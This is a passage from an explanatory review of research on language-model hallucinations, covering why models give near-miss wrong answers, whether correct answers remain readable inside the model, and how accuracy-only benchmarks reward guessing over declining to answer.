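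They report that 40 to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the correct answer, and 20 to 40% appeared with the subject more often than the correct answer did. Both ranges come from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) alone. The table also includes the other five models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters.

| Question | Median popularity of truth when ChatGPT was wrong | Median popularity of ChatGPT's wrong answer | Wrong answers more popular than truth, other models | Wrong answers more often mentioned with the subject, other models |
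|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film director | 21 | 5 | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Song performer | 31.5 | 39 | 44–60% | 9–16% |
| Player's birthplace | 75 | 186 | 69–79% | 33–47% |

A share of 40 to 70% is weak evidence by itself. If the true director and the wrong one were random draws from the same group, the wrong one would be more popular about half the time, or slightly less because of ties. The baseline is probably higher, because models tend to miss questions with obscure answers. The correct performer's median popularity was 64 for songs ChatGPT got right and 31.5 for songs it got wrong. A performer picked at random from the whole set would therefore usually be more popular than one ChatGPT failed to name.

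The film and song results give little reason to think that popular answers displace obscure ones. The typical wrong director that ChatGPT named was much less popular than the true one. In four of the five other models, at least half of the wrong directors had no recorded Wikipedia document in common with the film.

For birthplaces, by contrast, ChatGPT's typical wrong city was more popular than both the correct city and the cities it got right, which had a median popularity of 132. Its 8,667 wrong answers included only about 1,150 different cities. But a model that knows nothing about a player does best to guess a big city, because more players come from big cities. The preference for popular cities could therefore be sensible guessing rather than a common fact displacing a stored birthplace.

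Shuffling a model's wrong answers among the players it got wrong would be one way to check this. If the shuffled answers are more popular than the correct ones as often as the original answers were, the result reflects a general preference for big cities rather than anything about the individual player. Ni and colleagues don't report this baseline.

### Using popularity to correct confidence

Ni and colleagues used popularity more effectively to detect wrong answers. They measured a model's confidence as the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. Across the six models, this confidence averaged 0.765 on wrong answers. They then trained a small network to estimate the chance that an answer was correct from this confidence, the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer, and how often the two appear together. The network's estimates averaged 0.254 on wrong answers.

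Popularity data accounted for only a small part of that fall. A standard method that rescales confidence using examples of right and wrong answers, without popularity data, brought the figure down to 0.305, about 90% of the improvement. Popularity data helped more with telling right answers from wrong ones. With rescaling alone, the researchers could classify 77.1% of answers correctly, and adding popularity data raised this to 83.7%.

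Most of that gain came from counting how often the subject and the answer appear together. If no Wikipedia document mentions both a film and its supposed director, the answer is probably wrong. This is close to looking the answer up. It worked well for films and songs but added only about one point for birthplaces.

The method needs the model's token probabilities, a set of its answers already marked right or wrong, a database of entities, and a copy of Wikipedia to search. When the models estimated popularity themselves, the method sorted 79.0% of answers correctly, so most of the benefit disappeared. A network trained on one model's answers still helped with another's, but the benefit was smaller when the type of question changed.

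### When a decisive clue loses

A test from July 2026 is closer to the original idea, because it sets a long description that fits two people against a short clue that fits only one. For *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One illustrative prompt describes a physicist and university teacher who made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the possible answers. A model that answers "Einstein" has followed his strong link to relativity, although the clue rules him out.

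The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two levels of reasoning. When the prompt gave only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. Gemini had helped to write the questions, which may have favoured it. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level produced no errors, and the worst error rate was 3.4%.

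Many of the errors occurred even though the model knew the relevant facts. The researchers also asked about the fact behind each clue separately for each scientist. With little reasoning, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. More reasoning cut Claude's overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but barely helped GPT-5.2.

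Fame does not explain which scientist the models chose. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions but in only 45 to 57% of the errors, depending on the model. In every model setting, errors were less likely when the wrong candidate was more famous. Hu and colleagues conclude that specific associations, such as the link between a person and an award or a field, draw models to the wrong answer. This fits Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where the common element was an answer in a particular context. It also suggests that the number of Wikipedia editions is a poor measure of what could displace a fact.

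The researchers did not measure how often any association appeared in training data, so the role of frequency is an inference. In their theorem, the odds of the wrong answer depend on how much more common its association is. But the theorem assumes that once the choice is down to two candidates, the rest of the prompt, including the clue, does not change their relative odds. A looser version lets the clue shift the odds by a limited factor, which a large enough difference in frequency still outweighs.

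*It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, a small personal study by a blogger, used about 2,250 calls to Claude models and cost about $50. Much of it concerns an episode of the sitcom "Seinfeld" in which Jerry takes a lie-detector test. Jerry's friend George is a strong competing answer to the question of who took the test, because he is the show's habitual liar and says the episode's best-known line about lying.

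When the blogger correctly mentioned Jerry in a badly typed question, Claude Opus 4.8 said it was George in 19 of 30 attempts. Its successor, Opus 5, did so in 2 of 30. Yet Opus 4.8 made only one error in 180 attempts at a clear, direct question, so it could recall the fact. Bad typing did not affect answers about five well-documented facts that the blogger also tested. One wrong answer was a composite that gave George a girlfriend called Gwen, a real character who dates Jerry in another episode.

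The study's explanation is that people retell the George version more often, or that it suits the character better. Only the first of these concerns frequency, and nobody counted the retellings. When Sonnet 5, another Claude model, wrongly corrected the user, it named Elaine or Kramer instead of George, which is hard to attribute to a single dominant version in the training text. Claude models also did most of the grading, and the blogger spot-checked the grades.

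### Do larger models overshadow more?

According to the law, larger models more often replace rare facts with common ones. This seems to conflict with evidence that these models recall rare facts better. For example, Smith and colleagues found that larger models can produce correct references to less-cited papers.

The two results can both be true of the same models because they measure different things. Smith and colleagues scored the overall quality of the references, while $R$ measures one kind of error, giving the common answer to a rare question. Suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 rare questions right, gives the common answer to 20 and gives some other wrong answer to 60. A larger model gets 50 right, gives the common answer to 30 and gives some other wrong answer to 20. Accuracy on the rare questions rises from 20% to 50%, and if both models answer every common question correctly,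 $R$ also rises, from 0.2 to 0.3.

Whether $R$ rises with model size is less certain. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random-token statements and measured overshadowing after every pass through the data. The rate often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero. Both the rise and the fall came sooner in larger models. Larger models could therefore show more overshadowing than smaller ones early in training and less later.

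The researchers attribute this pattern to the order in which training corrects errors. Common statements account for most of the model's total error at first, so training mainly improves those. Once the model has learned them, rare statements make up a larger share of the remaining error, and training begins to correct them. As overshadowing declined, some attention heads began to focus on the token that distinguishes a rare prompt from a common one.

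This is hard to reconcile with the law, because Zhang and colleagues say they trained their models to convergence, and they still found more overshadowing in the larger ones. Huang, Yan and colleagues suggest that real models remain partly in the earlier phase because their training data is so large and varied. In their experiments, larger datasets did slow the recovery. Developers usually increase model size and data together, so the two effects would counteract each other.

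Ni and colleagues' results for three sizes of Qwen2.5 allow a rough check on real facts. Multiplying each model's error rate by the share of its wrong answers that were more popular than the correct one gives the proportion of all questions that received a more popular wrong answer.

| Question | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film director | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| Song performer | 53% | 33% | 42% |
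| Player's birthplace | 70% | 73% | 73% |

The proportion did not rise steadily with model size. It was lower in both larger models for films and songs, and nearly flat for birthplaces. This measure differs from $R$, because a more popular answer has not necessarily displaced a rarer one. Still, the evidence that overshadowing increases with model size comes mainly from artificial statements and models of up to 13 billion parameters, so extending the claim to the much larger systems in use today would be risky.

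## Correct answers that are present but not given

In Hu and colleagues' test, models often chose the wrong one of two scientists even though they had correctly answered a separate question about each. A similar but wrong answer therefore does not always mean the model lacks the correct one.

If a model answers "Chicago" when asked for Obama's birthplace, the correct answer, "Honolulu", could still be present in several senses. Researchers might be able to decode it from a middle layer, get it by rewording the question, or bring it out by editing the model's internal state. An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another, and the model may still answer wrongly when the correct answer passes all of them.

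### Early and late failures

In 2024, Yu and colleagues tried to locate the step at which recall fails by examining MLP outputs at the subject when three open models answered wrongly. If the correct answer did not reach the top 1% of the vocabulary in any layer, they attributed the error to enrichment, the early step that gathers the subject's attributes. If it did, they attributed the error to extraction, the later step in which attention selects the requested attribute. Extraction failures made up 78% of Llama-2's errors and 70% of Pythia's, but only 33% of GPT-J's.

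When the researchers added random noise to the subject, the model switched to preferring the correct answer in about 55% of attempts for extraction failures, but only 14% for enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues write that models were less certain when enrichment failed, but by their own averages the models were slightly less certain when extraction failed.

The 1% threshold is loose. Llama-2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so an answer counted as retrieved if it ranked among the top 320 in a single layer. A list that long could include many American cities, and "Honolulu" could be among them without any special link to Obama's birth.

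### The selection margin

*On the Tip of the Tongue*, by Valeria Ruscio and Keiran Thompson, is the most detailed study of correct answers that a model fails to give. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each from Mallen and colleagues' set about famous and obscure subjects. They put three worked examples before each question so that the models would start directly with the answer. They counted a failure when the first token of the correct answer did not have the highest logit among tokens containing a letter or digit. Each model failed on between 358 and 426 questions.

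The selection margin describes each failure with one number:

$$M = z_a - z_b$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of the correct answer's first token and $z_b$ is the logit of its strongest rival. The model selects the correct token if $M$ is positive. Each logit is itself a product:

$$z_a = \pi_a \lVert W_a \rVert$$

$W_a$ is the token's output vector, which is fixed after training, and $\lVert W_a \rVert$ is its length. The support $\pi_a$ is how far the model's final vector extends in the direction of $W_a$, and it changes with the question.

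Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output vectors for "Honolulu" and "Chicago" both have length 1. If the final vector gives Honolulu a support of 9 and Chicago a support of 11, the margin is −2 and the model answers "Chicago". The margin is the same whether Chicago gained its support through blending, frequency or something else, so it describes how an error happens at the last step but not its cause.

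### Reading the answer from the middle layers

Ruscio and Thompson used three methods to test whether the correct token was readable before the final layer. The first was the logit lens. It can be inaccurate in the middle of a network, so the second method translates each layer's vector into the form the final layer uses before reading it. For the third, they trained a probe, a small separate model, to tell correct answers from decoys.

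The decoys were up to eight answers to other questions about the same relation. To count as readable, "Honolulu" would have to score higher in the middle layers than eight other birthplaces. This test is much stricter than requiring the answer to reach the top 1% of the vocabulary, which "Honolulu" could do just by being a city.

By this standard, the correct answer was readable in 23 to 42% of failures with the logit lens, 33 to 43% with the translated version and 27 to 31% with the trained probe. The methods often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10 to 16% of them.

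A probe might also learn to pick answers for reasons unrelated to the question. As a control, the researchers trained an identical probe on labels that marked a random candidate as correct. This control flagged 10 to 15% of failures, close to the one in nine expected by chance with eight decoys. The real probe flagged 14 to 21 percentage points more, so some correct answers are detectable inside the model even though it does not give them. Still, each method on its own found no readable answer in more than half of the failures.

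The trace also seems to affect the output. Removing the correct token's direction from a middle layer where the logit lens could detect it reduced the final margin by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. Some of this drop is automatic, because the residual stream is a sum and carries earlier contributions forward.

### Adding support for the correct answer

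Ruscio and Thompson then asked how much support the correct token was missing in each failure. They raised that token's support to the median level the same model gave correct answers when it succeeded.

In the Honolulu example, suppose this median is 12. The edit raises Honolulu's support from 9 to 12, but it also raises Chicago's if the two output vectors overlap. If their cosine similarity is 0.2, Chicago gains 3 × 0.2 and reaches 11.6, so Honolulu wins by 0.4. If it is 0.4, Chicago reaches 12.2 and still wins. The researchers could thus calculate in advance which failures the edit could not repair. These made up 7 to 16% of the total, and the edit repaired none of them, as predicted.

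The table gives the results as shares of each model's failures.

| Model | Readable by trained probe | Readable by shuffled-label probe | First token recovered by adding support | Full answer correct after adding support | First token recovered by removing frequency direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.1% | 13.9% | 83.0% | 30.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.2% | 13.3% | 83.0% | 33.7% | 3.4% |
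| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 27.8% | 11.8% | 92.2% | 35.1% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2% | 12.6% | 84.9% | 38.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8% | 11.2% | 90.7% | 34.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 30.3% | 10.6% | 90.6% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3% | 14.9% | 89.3% | 33.0% | 1.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.6% | 10.0% | 87.0% | 33.9% | 5.4% |

Adding support recovered the correct first token in 83 to 92% of failures. A random change of the same size recovered at most 0.6%, and adjusting only the rival's support to a typical level recovered 3 to 8%.

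The researchers had to know the correct token to make the edit, and writing it into the final vector could work just as well for a fact the model had never learned, so these high rates are not evidence that the models had learned the answers. In fact, when the researchers paired failures that had a readable answer with unreadable failures that had similar margins, the edit recovered 7 to 16 percentage points fewer of the readable ones. The edit is also not a practical fix, because applying it to a new question requires already having the correct answer.

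Even after the edit, the models gave the whole correct answer in only 30 to 38% of failures. The researchers edited only the first step, so a first token such as "San" could still lead to San Diego instead of San Antonio.

The last column tests whether common tokens win because of their frequency. The final vector, averaged over all the questions, favoured the wrong token over the correct one in 67 to 82% of failures, and this default preference was linked to how common each token is. Some of this preference is expected, because the wrong token in each comparison is always one that won. Frequency may give common tokens an advantage, but removing the direction associated with it recovered only 1.7 to 5.4% of the answers, compared with 0.5 to 2.1% for a random change.

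The main edit was weaker in the smallest models of a newer family, Qwen3. It recovered the first token in 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters, 57% at 1.7 billion, 75% at 4 billion, 73% at 8 billion and 85% at 14 billion. In the smallest model, the rival stayed ahead in about half of all failures even with the added support. Removing the frequency direction did no better than a random change in any of the five models.

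Ruscio and Thompson have also corrected an earlier version of the study. Its code rescaled the final vector twice, and for Qwen2.5-3B the distorted vector matched the model's own top token only 16% of the time. They originally reported that adding support almost never worked in this model. The corrected figure is 91%, although they also changed the prompts. They have withdrawn their conclusion that models fall into two types, some limited by weak support for the answer and others by strong rivals. The comparison of readable and unreadable failures in the eight original models is provisional, because repeated questions may have mixed up some records. The Qwen3 runs avoid this problem and show a difference in the same direction.

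### The same question in other words

A correct answer to a reworded question is more direct evidence that the model has the fact. Ruscio and Thompson tried four formats for each question, such as "Question: … Answer:" and "Q: … A:". They searched 500 questions for ones that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another, and found 18 to 45 per model, so changing the format alone seldom corrected a wrong answer.

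For these questions, the researchers took the vector at the last position, three-quarters of the way through the network, and copied it from the successful version into the failing one. The failing version then produced the correct first token in 56 to 89% of cases. A vector from a different question did so in at most 12%, which is unsurprising because it would normally carry a different answer.

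Copying only the outputs of the late MLPs recovered 50 to 90%. Copying only the late attention outputs recovered 24 to 64%, and clearly did better than copying from a different question in only two of the eight models. Yu and colleagues traced extraction failures to late attention. The copying results suggest that the late MLPs can also carry the missing support, but they do not show that attention matters less.

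*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) looks for cases where a model knows a fact but, after a small change to the prompt, gives a wrong answer and is highly certain of it. It calls this CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". A model counts as knowing a fact if it answers correctly once with greedy decoding and in five further samples.

The researchers then put one of two short texts before the question. One sounds like a child asking for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are preparing for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. The researchers measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the first answer token, and set the threshold for each measure at the value that best separated correct answers from errors.

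Across models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, roughly 10 to 40% of the errors on known facts were above the certainty threshold. These high-certainty errors tended to occur on the same questions in both versions. When the researchers measured certainty by probability, 18 to 36% of the questions with a high-certainty error in either version had one in both, compared with 3 to 13% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size.

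Simhi and colleagues describe the changes as "seemingly trivial", a description that fits the child's request better than the Alice and Bob text. That text also says that Alice is the smarter student, that Bob only needs to pass, and that Bob will answer, so a model might reasonably continue it with a mediocre student's mistakes. The errors in the child version are harder to explain this way. The researchers did not classify the wrong answers by how close they were to the truth, so the share of near misses is unknown.

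For larger models, the best evidence comes from Calderon and colleagues. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98% of the facts in their test but, without intermediate reasoning, failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Rephrasing the questions had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons, so wording did not explain the failures. The direction of the question mattered more. A model may store the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail to name the band when asked which one played its first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 83% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed the order. The reversed questions were no harder when the researchers offered four possible answers.

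Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models with built-in reasoning had stored but could not recall directly, compared with about 5 to 20% of the facts that did not count as stored. This is good evidence that many of the missing answers were in the model. However, the size of the gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly.

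### Missing content and failed retrieval

Interfering with attention directly is another way to distinguish an absent answer from an inaccessible one. When a model processes a token, attention compares a query from that token with a key from each earlier token. The better the match, the more the model takes from the earlier token's value. A model could therefore fail because the value contains the wrong information or because the keys direct attention to the wrong token.

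In *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026) took pairs of similar prompts with different answers and swapped their keys, their values or both, using open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. When only the values were swapped, the models gave the other prompt's answer in 50 to 90% of cases, and when both were swapped, they did so every time. When only the keys were swapped, the models did not switch to the other answer, but their accuracy on the original question fell to about 30 to 40%. Dinh and colleagues compare this last result to a person forgetting something that is still in memory.

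The experiment shows that wrong content and failed retrieval can have different effects, but not which causes ordinary near misses, because the researchers supplied the wrong content themselves. Swapping both keys and values gives the model almost everything that attention would read from the other prompt, so it is not surprising that the model answers that prompt. When only the keys were wrong, the models mostly lost the correct answer without adopting the specific wrong one, so failed retrieval alone does not explain why a near miss is close to the truth.

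### Commitment to an early token

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* argues that a model commits to a wrong answer as soon as it samples an early token. The disturbance mentioned earlier, which spoiled up to 87.5% of correct continuations, replaced one internal vector with one from a false continuation. The reverse replacement repaired a false continuation in at most 33.3% of trials. The paper proposes that a model can easily enter a wrong path but has difficulty leaving it.

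The study is too small to support much of this. It tested one 1.5-billion-parameter model on 61 prompts, only 14 of which were plain factual questions, with 24 trials per condition. The same one-step replacement in the same layer succeeded 12.5% of the time in one test and 29.2% in another, so the 33.3% success rate with four steps is weak evidence that repair takes several steps.

The asymmetry also has a simpler possible explanation. Rerunning the prompts without any replacement produced a correct answer only 10.4% of the time, so almost any disturbance might turn a correct answer into an incorrect one. The study tested whether unrelated vectors could correct a false answer, but not whether they could make a correct one wrong.

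The first token does not always decide the answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, examined errors from nine assistant models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16 to 47% of these errors, the model had given a combined probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the correct answer, and this share grew with model size. In about 80% of these cases, the model began with one of those tokens and went wrong later. For example, it might answer "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith".

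In the remaining cases, which made up only 3 to 10% of all errors, an incorrect first token had the highest probability. This can happen when the correct answer has several spellings. In one example, where the answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, for a total of 0.49. But it printed "Mos", the start of "Moscow", because that single token had 0.312. The selection margin compares single tokens, so it would count this as a loss for the correct answer despite its higher total probability. Such splitting is less common in larger assistant models, where the wrong token is usually chosen because its own probability is high.

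### Knowing the answer or narrowing the candidates

A readable token may only show that the model has narrowed the candidates. If a model knows that Obama is American but not where he was born, it could still rank "Honolulu" above Berlin, Lyon and Osaka. Ruscio and Thompson's decoys shared a relation with the correct answer but not necessarily a country, so this partial knowledge could make the answer readable. The shuffled-label control does not rule this out, because it only measures what a probe finds when it has learned nothing about the right answers. A harder test would use only decoys from the same country as the correct answer.

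The probability of a first token has the same weakness. A model may give "Adam" a high probability because of Adam Smith, but it may equally do so because of Adam Levine, or just because a man's name is likely at that point.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this objection more directly in a different paper also called *On the Tip of the Tongue*. They gave 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answer had at least two tokens. But a first token is a hint, so a model may guess the rest without knowing the answer, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" may guess Paris.

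To measure how much the hint alone contributes, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer. They tested each question with its own correct first token and with its partner's, which was wrong for it. The model had originally assigned the two tokens similar probabilities, so the correct one could not gain an advantage from the other already being less likely. They used only questions where the correct first token was not among the model's leading candidates.

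The four models tested often followed either hint, changing their original answer on 60 to 83% of questions after a correct start and 63 to 89% after a wrong one. However, they continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. If a model always recognised some correct starts and was equally likely to favour either start on the remaining questions, these figures would mean that it recognised about a fifth to a third of the correct starts. Narrowing the candidates could therefore account for many of the corrections, but it is not the whole explanation.

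A model may be able to recognise a correct answer but unable to find it. *Inside-Out (2025)* reports extreme cases in which an internal measure shows perfect knowledge of an answer, yet the model is very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated sampling. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters for each answer and choose the continuation it scored highest. The candidates included a correct answer for two-thirds of the questions, but the search brought little improvement. The model usually continued from the correct first character more confidently than from most of the others, but less confidently than from the first character of its own wrong answer.

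## Guessing when the fact is not known

Some near misses may occur because the model has no correct answer to retrieve. If it has learned something about the subject and what kind of answer the question needs, it can still guess, and an informed guess tends to be close to the truth.

Suppose someone asks a model where an obscure baseball player was born, and the model has learned only that he comes from Ohio. It answers "Columbus", the largest city in the state, but he was born in Dayton. "Columbus" is the best guess the model can make from what it has learned, and the error doesn't come from another fact displacing Dayton.

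Background knowledge of this kind improves how close a model's guesses are more than how often they are right. A model that knows nothing about a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. If it knows the month, the chance rises to about 1 in 30, and every wrong guess falls within 30 days of the truth. Near misses should therefore make up a growing share of errors as models learn more, even if the facts they store don't interfere with each other. The guessing explanation also needs fewer assumptions than blending or overshadowing.

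*Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, states this view most plainly. Alexander recalls guessing on multiple-choice tests at school, where a wrong answer carried no penalty. A pupil who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin could write "Thomas Edison", and one who doesn't know who negotiated a land purchase could write "John Smith", the most common name. Most pupils are too embarrassed to do this, but embarrassment doesn't stop a model. On his account, a model starts out guessing all the time because it is trained to predict the next token, and developers then have to train it to guess less. Only the first guess resembles the expected answer. Edison was a famous American inventor, like Eli Whitney, who is usually credited with the cotton gin, while "John Smith" draws on no knowledge of the subject.

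### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) formalize the guessing account mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They first ask why a model would produce false statements even if its training text contained none.

They divide all plausible texts into a set $\mathcal{V}$ of valid ones and a set $\mathcal{E}$ of errors, and imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

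$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items it misclassifies. The term $\delta$ compares the total probability that the model assigns to the texts it accepts with the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

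The proof covers the two ways a model can fail the test. If the model accepts a false text, that text makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test but more than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ of what the model generates, so it adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to the test's error rate. If the model rejects valid texts and $\delta$ is small, the total probability it gives to everything it rejects is about the same as the total those valid texts have in the training distribution. The model gives each rejected valid text at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so when errors far outnumber valid texts, nearly all of that probability must go to errors.

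The bound is nearly tight for a single birthday. Suppose a model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is below the threshold of 1/364 set by the 364 wrong dates, so the model rejects every date, including the true one. This is its only mistake, but the true date makes up half of the test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. Because the model accepts no dates, $\delta$ is zero. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

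A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large because that answer is rare in training text. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model that gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions by scaling all their probabilities up or down. A small $\delta$ is a weak form of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The bound therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues stress that a later model can avoid it by declining to answer.

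### Facts seen only once

The theorem does not predict which facts a model will get wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares the problem to sorting photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph, because there is no pattern to learn.

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a second bound. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. A "singleton" is a question that the training data answers exactly once. If $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by the number $N$ of training examples, then with at least 99% probability

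$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, such as 364 for birthdays. With 20% singletons, the headline result is an error rate of at least about 20%. The correction terms matter for small data sets. For birthdays, with $\delta$ at zero, the bound is about 8% when $N$ is one million and 18% when it is 100 million.

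The model may have memorised the singletons themselves, but their number indicates how many other facts never appeared in the training data. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Alan Turing devised this method of estimation. Similarly, if the training data contains many singletons, many questions will probably concern facts missing from it, and a calibrated model will mostly guess at the answers. Country capitals appear so often that the bound does not imply any errors about them, and models rarely get them wrong.

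Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". All three are dates, as requested, but none is a near miss, because his birthday is in autumn.

The replies about his doctoral dissertation are closer to the truth. He completed "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. GPT-4o gave the right university, the year 2002 and the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek-R1 gave Harvard and 2005, and a Llama model gave MIT and 2007, both with invented titles in roughly the right field. All three models gave the right kind of answer, and GPT-4o's guess may have come closest because it also had the right university.

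### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, might give such a reply 3 or 4 points out of 10, less than the 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains false statements.

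Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold $t$, state it in the question, and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns 0. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2). A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. A model that is 60% sure should decline, because its expected score from answering is −0.6 points. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 9 points at $t = 0.9$, and zero at $t = 0$, as in an ordinary accuracy test.

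*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature*, adds experiments on SimpleQA. Without special instructions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy would therefore place o4-mini higher, even though it gave far more false answers.

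When prompted to make its best guess, GPT-5-mini almost never declined to answer. Its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. If its other answers stayed about the same, about 9% of the extra guesses were right. This is far better than picking names or dates at random, so the model was using some relevant knowledge. The researchers did not record how many of the false answers were close to the truth.

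The experiments also test whether the scoring rule affects how worthwhile a safeguard looks. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and declined if they judged their two answers inconsistent. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this lowered accuracy for all four. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score with a 1-point penalty for each error rose from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where the models chose the better of their two answers instead of declining.

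When told the rule, the models declined more often as the penalty rose. But without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than three-quarters of the attempted answers were correct.

### What the theory leaves open

Kalai and colleagues explain why a language model gives a false answer, but not why it gives that particular one. In their analysis of arbitrary facts, every possible answer is equally likely to be correct, so nothing makes a guess likely to fall near the truth. Real facts are less arbitrary. For example, people are often born near where they grew up, and neighbouring states may have similar rules. A fuller theory of near misses would have to describe what related information the model has learned and how that affects its guess. Researchers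 could then test the theory's predictions of how often guesses are close against the errors models make.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the singleton bound also does not explain false references. A publication usually appears in many places, such as its author's website and other papers' reference lists, so few should be singletons. They suggest that a neural network stores this kind of information less reliably than a database does. Interference between stored facts could be one reason, so their account is compatible with the explanations in earlier sections.

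A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised a different, and correct, objection to Alexander's essay, which says that training does not penalize wrong guesses. Pretraining does penalize them. A model's loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so putting 99% on the wrong surname produces a high loss. The model minimizes its expected loss by spreading probability over surnames in proportion to how likely they are. This uncertainty disappears only when the model has to output a single token. Alexander's description fits post-training better, if that training rewards correct answers and treats errors and refusals alike.

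It is uncertain how far post-training works this way. OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause false answers, but argues that they influence which models developers build and release. Kalai and colleagues support this with their survey of tests, but they did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. On AA-Omniscience, recent models guess on between 4% and 59% of the questions they fail to answer correctly, though their developers face much the same public tests. The incentive is probably real, but developers evidently have considerable freedom to resist it.

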